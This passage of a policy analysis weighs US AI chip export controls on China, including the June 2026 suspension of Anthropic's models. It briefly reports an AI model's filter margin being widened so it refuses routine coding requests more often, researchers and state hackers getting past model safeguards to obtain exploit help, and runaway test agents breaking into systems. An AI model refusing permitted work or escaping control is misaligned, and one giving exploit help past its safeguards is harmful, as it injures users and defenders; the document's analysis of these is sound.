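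Money was probably a problem for some of the others. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, while 40,000 H200s with their servers would cost at least $1 billion at the prices assumed for the smuggling estimate. Z.ai could hardly have bought that many in 2025 even if Washington had allowed it. But it listed its shares in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, and by mid-July it was worth $65 billion. A company that can raise billions is more likely to be held back by a limit on chips, so the controls may matter more from now on than they did in 2025.

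### Evidence that they do not

DeepSeek's models of early 2025 convinced many people that the controls had failed. An updated R1, released in May 2025 and trained with an estimated 4 × 10^24 operations, scored 142.2 on Epoch AI's index, almost the same as OpenAI's o1, which was released five months earlier.

Supporters of the controls reply that DeepSeek had good chips. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), DeepSeek used the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 American rules. Officials restricted the H800 in October 2023. R1 is therefore evidence that the 2022 rules were too loose, but it is weak evidence about the later ones.

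The Chinese models of 2026 are harder to dismiss than R1. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with roughly an eleventh of the training compute. If training efficiency improves by a factor of 6 to 16 a year, an elevenfold shortage should have delayed Moonshot by ten to sixteen months. The difference may come from learning from American models or from errors in the compute estimates. Either way, a shortage of chips seems to have delayed Moonshot less than this calculation predicts.

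The controls may be working even if the lag is short, since Chinese developers with equal access to chips might have caught up completely. The lag also measures only the gap between each side's best models, so it would not reflect a chip shortage that kept a Chinese intelligence service from running thousands of copies of an excellent model.

Some critics argue that the controls have sped up China's AI progress, because shortages force engineers to use chips more efficiently. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article that makes this argument. The shortage probably did improve efficiency to some extent. But DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, and American companies can apply them to far larger clusters, so the shortage is unlikely to have given Chinese developers a lasting advantage.

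The same work cites historical research that found no substantial evidence that Cold War export controls had a major effect on Soviet technology. Historians face the same difficulty, since they cannot observe a Soviet Union that was free to buy Western computers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) similarly finds little current or historical evidence that a performance gap caused by export controls would last long. That may be right, but a temporary gap could still help defenders.

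If the controls are holding back Chinese AI, its lag behind American AI should grow as China's older chips wear out and American training runs get larger. Measurements of the trend differ. CAISI found in May that the general lag was growing, Artificial Analysis found it steady, and UK AISI found the lag in cyber capabilities shrinking.

Meta can buy as many advanced chips as it can afford, so its lag behind the leading American developers gives a rough idea of how far behind Chinese developers might have been without controls. Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, slightly less than Claude Opus 4.6 had scored two months earlier. If Chinese developers with free access to chips would also have been two months behind, the controls account for about two of the four months of lag that Epoch AI measures, or six of the eight that CAISI found for V4 Pro.

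This is only one company, and the margins of error on the two scores overlap. Chinese developers have also had less money than Meta, so they would have lagged further behind even without the controls, and the delay due to the controls would be smaller. A delay of two to six months seems a reasonable guess for general capability, but the evidence does not rule out zero. If the delay were much more than eight months, Chinese developers would have been on course to overtake the Americans without the controls.

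### How Chinese models reach small groups

A terrorist group or criminal gang can use a Chinese model as soon as the developer publishes the weights, even if its own country lags behind the United States in AI. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026, according to Forkast, four days after the British and American institutes reported that the model would attempt cyberattacks.

Nobody can recall published weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that websites can take a model down, which deters many casual users. Sophie points out in *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* that no company can refuse or monitor requests from a biological attacker with a downloaded copy.

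*Red Lines* (2026), the think-tank report that Huxiu translated, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release strong models openly. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls these releases a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and says that much of the models' use in the American economy is hard to track. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that chip controls limit what China can build but do not stop its open-weight models from competing worldwide.

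Controls aimed at China affect terrorists mainly by delaying the publication of Chinese models. They may delay terrorists less than they delay the Chinese developer, because a group can use whichever suitable model appears first. For example, if the controls held back a dangerous Chinese model from January to July, but an American or European company published an equally capable one in March, terrorists would wait two months rather than six. In 2026 the strongest open-weight models have been Chinese, so most of any delay to Chinese developers probably carries over to terrorists.

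The hardware needed to run a published model can add further delay. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of about 20 H200s, and running the model would take more. A criminal gang could afford to rent that many chips, but few amateurs own anything similar. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that smaller models able to run on consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

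Even a few months' delay could be useful against hacking. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Had the model arrived three months later, Firefox's developers would have had three more months to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. If open-weight models continue to lag by four to eight months, one will match GPT-6 Astra between January and May 2027, which fits the National Cyber Security Centre's forecast. But UK AISI cautions that past results do not show whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in hacking ability.

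Supporters of the controls seldom say how much time they need. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States should be and got no clear answer. Defenders could answer more easily if they started from a particular task, such as fixing a set of software flaws or checking orders for synthetic DNA. A two-month delay would help a company that updates its software every week much more than a government that still has to pass a law.

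The controls could also make open publication more attractive. A developer with too few chips to serve customers worldwide can publish a model's weights and let other companies run it on their own hardware. If shortages lead Chinese developers to publish models they would otherwise keep closed, the controls would delay those models but also put them within reach of small groups. It is unclear how often this happens. Chinese developers have other reasons to publish, such as winning users abroad, and they may publish less as their models become more valuable. Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest models closed.

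## What the controls cost, including lost science

The controls may have delayed Chinese AI by two to six months. Because of them, American companies have lost sales, China has retaliated, friendly countries have had trouble getting chips, and some research has probably not happened. Supporters of the controls cite AI's growing scientific ability as a reason to withhold chips, while critics object to the lost science.

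### What models discovered in 2026

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The company's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came from the same model. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI said the results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians still have to confirm, for the results with Lean proofs, that the statement the computer checked matches the one in the manuscript.

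In September Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a research group in Copenhagen said it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude contributed to work that specialists had largely prepared. That would still be useful, but it would be weak evidence that a country with enough chips doesn't need the specialists.

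### Discovery as a reason to withhold chips

Terrorists can do great harm with weapons invented long ago. A state seeking an advantage over other states needs something new, so it has more use for a model that can do original research. It might run thousands of copies on problems in materials or aerodynamics, which would take a great many chips. The controls are therefore better suited to the danger from states than to the danger from terrorists.

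But neither announcement concerned weapons. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations could establish whether their solutions always remain smooth. Missile engineers need good approximations and wind-tunnel tests, which they had before the proof. They also need factories and test ranges, which more chips will not supply. Anthropic judges that its models cannot yet replace the experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, which is another reason for caution. The danger seems plausible and is probably growing, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much a frontier model speeds up weapons research.

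### Discovery as a cost

When China's Foreign Ministry objected to the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called AI "a shared asset of all humanity" and accused the United States of depriving developing countries of their right to technological progress (Pakistan Today, *China to take action to safeguard interests against U.S. AI restrictions*, 2025). BIS itself had acknowledged that frontier models could help with drug development, climate modelling and health care.

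Several things reduce the loss to science. Scientists publish most discoveries, so patients in China can benefit from a drug that an American laboratory finds. Researchers in most other countries can use American models over the internet. Those in China have domestic models, which the small BioStudyBench test suggested are not far behind on routine work. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip not sold to China goes to another buyer, who may also use it for science.

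The loss could still be serious. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese researchers would have found a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year and the controls delay it by three months. That delay would mean 25,000 lives lost. If there is a one in ten chance that the controls delay such a discovery, the expected loss is 2,500 lives. But a new drug usually spends years in clinical trials, which more chips would do little to shorten, so a shortage of computing power may delay the finished treatment by less than it delays the laboratory research.

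People on both sides sometimes make inconsistent assumptions about how much the controls hold back Chinese AI. Critics can't claim both that Chinese developers barely notice the chip shortage and that it badly damages Chinese medicine, and supporters who think it cripples Chinese AI have to accept that it harms Chinese cancer research too. But the controls may reduce the scientific benefits of AI more than they reduce the risk of terrorism, which favours the critics. Science benefits from thousands of separate projects, so every missing chip may mean less research, whereas a terrorist group needs access to only one capable model.

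### Whether a rule can separate the two

BIS could try to license chips for hospitals and universities while refusing them to weapons laboratories, but the same chip can run both a cancer study and a weapons simulation. An inspector who counts the chips can't tell from the count what they are running. The November rule's exception for recommender systems already depends on exporters' reports about what a customer is running, and "medical research" would be a much vaguer category to check.

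Rules based on nationality are no better at separating legitimate uses from harmful ones, because they exclude foreign cancer researchers along with foreign spies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most powerful models, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). Officials later lifted the restrictions.

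A company that sells access to a model can see each request and refuse some of them, which a company that sells chips cannot do. Monitored access can therefore separate some harmful work from most science, but no chip rule seems able to. Intent can still be hard to judge from requests, as Anthropic found in the cases it disclosed in September.

Safety research has the same problem. A university in Singapore or Brazil that wants to test Kimi K3 on its own machines would need more than 20 H200s, and its supplier now needs an American licence to send them. The university could rent chips from an American cloud company instead, but it might not want to store the results of dangerous-capability tests on someone else's servers.

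### Lost sales and research spending

Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the three months to October 2026 made up about 2 per cent of its revenue. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that these were Hopper-series products, a line that includes the H200, and that Nvidia gave no reason for ending the shipments. China had provided 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, according to the Taiwanese news site cnyes (2025).

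If China had still provided 13 per cent of the latest quarter's $115.8 billion, Nvidia would have earned about $15 billion there, nearly $13 billion more than it did. That is about $50 billion a year, which is also Huang's figure for the size of China's whole AI market. Both numbers probably overstate the loss, because Chinese competitors would have taken some of the sales and Nvidia may have sold many of the same chips to other customers.

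Industry groups often argue that lost sales reduce research spending, which would eventually weaken the American lead that the controls are supposed to protect. This argument isn't very convincing for Nvidia. If the company put a tenth of the missing $50 billion into research, it would spend another $5 billion a year. That is about one week's profit at last quarter's rate, when it made $65.3 billion. The argument may be stronger for smaller chip designers and makers of chipmaking equipment, some of which depend much more on Chinese customers.

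Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, has argued more persuasively that American leadership depends on winning over every developer, including those in China. A programmer who learns to write software for Huawei's processors may keep using them and may take them to customers in other countries. That loss would build up slowly and not appear in one quarter's sales.

Nobody seems to have published a total for the cost of compliance. Exporters have to check who owns their customers, arrange laboratory tests and file reports. Bonnie Jenkins, the former under secretary who supports the controls, recalls companies complaining that the separate rules on arms exports made their lives "a living hell", which she and The Steady State give as an example of the pressure officials should expect. A company of Nvidia's size can easily pay for more lawyers, but a small reseller may stop selling to countries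 where sales need a licence.

### Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Critics of the controls, including Huang, argue that refusing to sell chips to Chinese companies gives Huawei a protected market at home. Investors seem to agree. The day after BIS announced the remote-access rule, shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose as much as 9 per cent, while those of the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell more than 6 per cent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Huawei's reported shipments, which nearly doubled in a year, are also consistent with this argument.

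But China was already trying to build a self-sufficient chip industry before the controls began. The congressional report that Wilkins quotes describes American policy since 2018 as a response to those efforts. The controls may have made the efforts more urgent.

Chinese buyers have also held back when American chips were available. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the rules, yet sold only $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. These sales are unclear evidence for some people's conclusion that selling more chips would not have kept China dependent. The H20 was a weak chip, and three years of restrictions had already given buyers a reason to distrust American supplies. A year later they spent $2.4 billion on licensed Hopper chips, so many buyers still wanted American hardware when they could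 get something better than the H20.

Chinese developers were also still planning to rely on foreign computing power, which suggests that China was not close to fully replacing American technology. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips.

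Withholding finished chips increases demand for Chinese ones, while withholding chipmaking machines and fast memory limits how many China can make. Restricting chips but not machines would therefore help Huawei. The United States has restricted both, which has probably made Chinese companies more determined to replace American chips but also made it harder for them to do so. Over a few years, the added difficulty seems likely to matter more than the added determination. Over ten or fifteen years it may not, and by then the United States would have lost both the Chinese market and its leverage over China.

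### Minerals and other retaliation

In August 2023 China began restricting exports of gallium, used in power electronics and radio equipment, and germanium, used in infrared optics and optical fibre. The price of gallium rose sharply and buyers looked for other suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). China added antimony in September 2024. In December 2024 it banned exports of all three, and of superhard materials, to the United States in retaliation for the Biden administration's wider chip restrictions.

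China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). These materials go into semiconductors, satellites and military equipment, so the chip controls, which officials defend on security grounds, have also made it harder to supply the American armed forces.

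China imposed its controls on rare earths in April 2025 during a dispute over tariffs, so they should not be attributed to the chip controls. It is less clear whether the expansion of October 2025 should be. It came shortly after Washington extended its blacklist to the affiliates of listed companies, and the two governments then paused both measures together. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended its affiliates rule until 9 November 2026, and has since extended the suspension, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*. Retaliation therefore reduces the United States' access to minerals and also leads it to give up restrictions to regain that access.

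China has suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027, and its newer rare-earth controls until 10 January. But Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that exporters still need Chinese licences and may not sell for American military use.

The remote-access rule put this arrangement at risk. The Business Times describes a tacit understanding in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting the minerals. Guo said the rule overstretched the concept of national security and ran "counter to the consensus reached between the two sides". In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, he also calls it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States was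 applying its law to other countries' trade. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. A week later, the ministry extended the pause on the minerals ban by two months. China therefore seems to be holding retaliation in reserve for the January negotiations.

### China's own technology controls

On 16 October 2026 China published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it plans to restrict or ban, 23 of which concern AI. PBS News reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for settings such as national defence. China could also restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more parameters or with certain world-leading abilities.

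The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, which is close to the American argument. An analyst at the research company Omdia saw the draft as a response to Western restrictions. Both explanations may be right. The draft is also hard to reconcile with Guo's statement that AI belongs to all humanity.

The draft could also hurt American researchers, because it covers five biomedical technologies, including some in cell and gene therapy. Scientists who depend on Chinese methods might have to wait for permission to use them or develop their own.

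Yet the draft's 2-trillion-parameter limit could reduce the danger from terrorists more than the American chip controls do. Kimi K3 is above the limit, so if China treats publishing a model's weights as an export, Moonshot might need permission to release a model of that size for anyone to download. It is unclear whether the final rules will apply to publication, and a smaller model can still be good at hacking. But the Chinese government could directly stop the release of dangerous weights if it wanted to, while the United States can only try to delay the training.

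### The newly licensed countries

The licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil affects many buyers who have never dealt with China. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, says these include telecoms companies, research institutes and government-backed AI projects. He expects new projects to be delayed by months and says lenders will wait if nobody can tell them when the chips will arrive (CNA, *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*). Some Malaysian deals were already on hold before the rule came out.

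A lot of borrowed money depends on those deliveries. Lenders have lent about $49 billion against data centres in the region over three years, according to a Bloomberg figure in HeadTopics' *Nvidia Q3 Sales Hit $115.8B*. If half of those data centres had to wait six months for chips and the loans carried 8 per cent interest, the owners would pay about $1 billion in interest while the buildings earned nothing. That sum is small for Nvidia but could bankrupt some of the owners, especially those counting on Chinese tenants.

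Singapore's public reaction was polite. The government said it was studying the rule and exploring "trusted access" for its companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials carry out checks. He also said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. In 2025 figures, Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's reported sales but used only 1 per cent of the chips. Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to comply. Official reactions from Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil are harder to find.

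These governments have good reason not to complain loudly, because BIS considers their cooperation when it reviews applications. Their companies face a harder choice. In Okun and Viterale's *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies sums up the American message as "you can't have Chinese customers, period". The rule is not a complete ban, but a cautious data-centre owner may well treat it as one.

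Companies that obey the American controls could also face legal trouble in China. When the United States warned companies in May 2025 about using Huawei's AI chips, China's Commerce Ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law, according to SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*. If China took the same position on the new rule, a Malaysian company with business in the United States and China could not satisfy both governments.

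The security reason for exempting American companies from the country licences is that BIS can supervise them more easily. But the exemption also gives Amazon, Google and Microsoft an advantage over local competitors, which makes the charge of protectionism more believable in the countries whose help the United States needs. Jenkins notes that export controls work best when other countries restrict the same goods. A country whose companies lose business to exempt American ones has less reason to impose matching restrictions.

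### Cooperation on the dangers themselves

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and warn each other directly about serious incidents.

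The channel could help in a case like the July attack on Hugging Face. If hundreds of runaway American test agents broke into a Chinese bank, the Chinese government might reasonably suspect an American intelligence operation, and a quick, believable explanation could prevent a dangerous response. But the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what information each side would share.

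Negotiators have tied the US-China AI dialogue to trade. China's Commerce Ministry says the dialogue is part of the two countries' economic talks, with Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in charge, and that they had held a first session by late September. The next session is due by the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The same two officials therefore deal with tariffs, minerals and AI safety. This gives the dialogue senior attention, but also makes it easy for either side to cancel a safety meeting in protest at a chip rule.

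So far the controls have not prevented talks between the United States and China. The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, well after the first controls, and Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days after BIS announced the remote-access rule. China's account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The controls may even have given China a reason to negotiate.

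The controls may also do less visible damage to technical cooperation. CAISI, which tests Chinese models for the US, is part of the department that enforces the chip controls. A Chinese developer might hesitate to give it early access to a model, or to admit that the model had a dangerous ability, for fear of tighter restrictions. Trump also has reservations about sharing. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he claims that the US leads by at least a year, though testers have measured four to eight months, and he gives that lead as a reason not to "open it up".

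### Taiwan

Some critics think the controls make a war over Taiwan more likely. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. When Chinese companies could buy those chips freely, a war that destroyed the factories would have hurt China badly. The more the United States cuts China off from the chips, the less China would lose in such a war, and the greater the United States' loss would be by comparison. Some critics also worry that Chinese leaders might act early if they believed they were about to fall permanently behind. Critics sometimes mention Japan, which attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, a few months after the United States cut off its oil.

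One important weakness in the comparison with Japan is that China makes AI chips, and more of them every year, whereas Japan had almost no oil of its own and would have run out. China also claimed Taiwan long before anybody built a chip factory there, and it would lose far more than chips in a war. It could not expect to capture a working industry, because the factories depend on foreign machines, parts and engineers. Supporters add that controls which weaken the Chinese military could make an attack less likely.

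There is almost no direct evidence for either view. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls upset Beijing more than anything else right now, "other than maybe Taiwan". That suggests the controls are a serious grievance, but not that China would fight over them. Even a small effect would matter. If a war would cost $10 trillion and the controls raised or lowered its annual probability by 0.1 percentage points, the expected cost or benefit would be $10 billion a year. Nobody can say with confidence which it would be.

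## Whether other measures would do the same at lower cost

Chip controls apply long before any attack and are meant to keep a foreign developer from training a model that someone else might later misuse. Governments and companies can also act later, by restricting the finished model, monitoring who uses it, fixing the software it could be used to attack, or refusing to sell attackers the DNA they need. If one of these measures reduces the danger as much and does less damage, chip controls fail the test of necessity.

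### The June 2026 order

The most direct alternative is to control the model itself, which the United States tried for nearly three weeks in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work under the Project Glasswing programme.

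On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, he told the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", threatened criminal and civil penalties, and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The licence requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

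Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in an article on Mondaq. One was the power in section 4817 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. The other was BIS's power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found some factual basis for seeing such a risk, given what the models could reportedly do, but no precedent for using it to justify a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

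Lawyers also doubted that using a model counts as an export, because the customer receives only answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS had advised that remote use of software was not an export. Commerce could reply that a customer who asks enough questions can distil the model, so giving access amounts to handing it over. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a foreigner in the United States may receive the machine-readable form of a program without this counting as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's legal theory plausible, because some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technical information. One of Anthropic's customers, with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June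 to have the order struck down.

### The argument over the order

The reported cause was a discovery by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. Amazon's chief executive told officials about this, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Officials may also have feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Tech Policy Press warns that this account comes from a single source.

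Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a finding, and said the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that all eight other models the company later tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. A security researcher quoted by the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the government's order, had seen the findings and thought the Amazon team had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

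Rozenshtein reports the government's case as put by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and that officials used export controls only after Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official gave Axios a similar account. There is a reasonable argument for the government's position. Only the safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself thought better at hacking than all but the most skilled experts. If one bypass worked, officials could not know within a few days whether the next would expose much more, and a short pause would give engineers time to find out.

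That argument supports a pause, but not one based on nationality. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order also did little about the behaviour in Amazon's report, because anyone could get the same help from other models. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but anyone with access to those models could repeat the tests. Officials had a milder option only if Anthropic was willing to fix the problem, and the two sides disagree about whether it refused.

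On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed restricted until Commerce lifted the whole order on 30 June, and went back on sale the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the restrictions.

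The government therefore got a better filter and closer cooperation from the order, but neither required a worldwide shutdown. Officials also reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking capabilities. They might have had technical reasons for singling out Anthropic, but the Defense Secretary, who was already in a dispute with the company, publicly celebrated the order, and that made it look less like a neutral safety measure.

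### What allied users lost

Businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost both models without notice and usually had no claim under their contracts. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how some had built the models into their daily operations, which stopped in the middle of tasks. Cyber defenders also lost access. At the end of June, Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5, the stronger version, beyond a set of American organisations. Some foreign defenders may therefore have waited longer for it than the public waited for Fable 5.

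The loss of trust may have mattered more than the nineteen days. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. CEPA, an American think tank on European policy, reports that European and Asian customers have since looked for other suppliers, and that Chinese open-weight models appeal to them because no country can suddenly cut off access. Nobody seems to have counted how many customers have switched.

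In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, writes that strict American controls on products including night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption encouraged buyers to find other suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski add the example of satellite navigation. The United States never cut Europe off from GPS, but its ability to do so helped persuade Europe to build Galileo. A customer who switches from Fable 5 to a downloaded Chinese model also moves from a service that can refuse dangerous requests to a model that cannot, so an order meant to reduce misuse could eventually increase it.

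### Securing the weights

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights avoids the cost of training it and the developer's safeguards. Good security at a few companies therefore protects the safeguards on American models and much of what chip controls are meant to achieve.

American law does not generally require a license to export model weights. The November 2026 rule removed the Diffusion Rule's control on them, according to Holland & Knight. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) instead proposes duties for developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to guard against outsiders and disloyal employees, pay testers to try to break in, and report a theft of weights within 15 days of discovering it. They could also warn the government and one another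 about distillation.

Rules requiring AI laboratories to protect their models from theft would mainly stop foreign intelligence services, because few others could steal a model from a leading laboratory. They would protect against amateurs and criminals only indirectly, by preventing a stolen model from ending up on the open internet. The protection would last until the first successful theft. Security also costs money and slows down researchers by restricting how they move models, but the burden would fall on a few very rich companies, and data centres in Malaysia would not have to do anything.

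Protecting model weights from theft does not replace chip controls, since a state that trains its own model has no need to steal one. But chip controls depend on that protection, because the harder it is for a state to buy computing power, the more it gains from stealing a model. Tightening the controls without improving security would therefore make theft more attractive.

### Customer checks and safeguards

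A company that sells access to a model can check who its customers are and what they ask for. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan conversations and block what looks dangerous. They are set to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a trick that gets slightly past the filter reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made this margin wider than ever for Fable 5, and widened it again with the new filter in June. As a result, the model now refuses programmers' routine coding requests more often.

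No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June, meaning a trick that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic expects that someone eventually will. It therefore also keeps customers' data for 30 days, so that it can look for misuse afterwards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun to draft a common scale for judging a jailbreak by four things:

- how much it adds to what weaker tools can do;
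- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily others could find it.

Amazon's discovery would score low on the first of these if Anthropic's tests are right. Officials could have judged the bypass against an agreed scale in June, but the companies drafting the scale have an interest in setting a high bar for government action. Reddie similarly points out that companies relied on as gatekeepers have commercial reasons to let customers in.

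These checks work best against amateurs, who have few ways around them. But criminals can buy access to stolen accounts, and the GTG-1002 hackers, working for a state, talked their way past Claude's safeguards before Anthropic caught them. The checks burden honest users much less than a ban on foreigners would.

Governments can also require checks on people who rent chips, as the November rule already does for large customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that even when a sale needs no licence, suppliers must warn the buyer that one will be needed if the buyer later provides companies from restricted countries with computing power above the rule's threshold. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the customer relationships of both data centre owners and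 financiers may be affected.

A rule that covered people who rent chips just to run a downloaded model would need a much lower limit and would apply to many universities and small companies. It might still be worthwhile if it required only proof of identity, as banks do, and licences were required only for large clusters.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get round any single point of control and recommends several layers, including limits on training compute and on access to finished models. That seems right, provided officials weigh what each extra layer prevents against its cost.

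### Giving defenders a head start

On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to Compliance Week, it directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give federal agencies a new model up to 30 days early, then give it to trusted partners before the public. The order also set up a clearinghouse through which agencies deal with software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has agreed to take part.

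After the June shutdown, companies may have wondered how voluntary this was. OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the process was not quite "optimal".

Early access to AI systems can help defenders a good deal. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that looks for software flaws, found a critical one in the widely used SQLite database in July 2025. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and the developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. They also cite an IBM survey in which organisations that used AI extensively in security saved over $2 million per breach on average. That figure is weaker evidence, because such organisations may simply be richer and better run.

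A month of early access is useful even compared with the chip controls. If those controls have delayed Chinese models by two to six months, a month of early access gives defenders between a sixth and a half as much extra time, with almost no effect on trade. The time gained from the two measures adds up, because early access lets defenders start work sooner and chip controls may delay a comparable open-weight model.

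Only organisations that install fixes promptly benefit. Defenders in allied countries also depend on the US government to give them access, and the June exemption favoured American organisations. A month helps much less in biology, since nobody can develop and stockpile a vaccine in that time.

### Screening DNA orders

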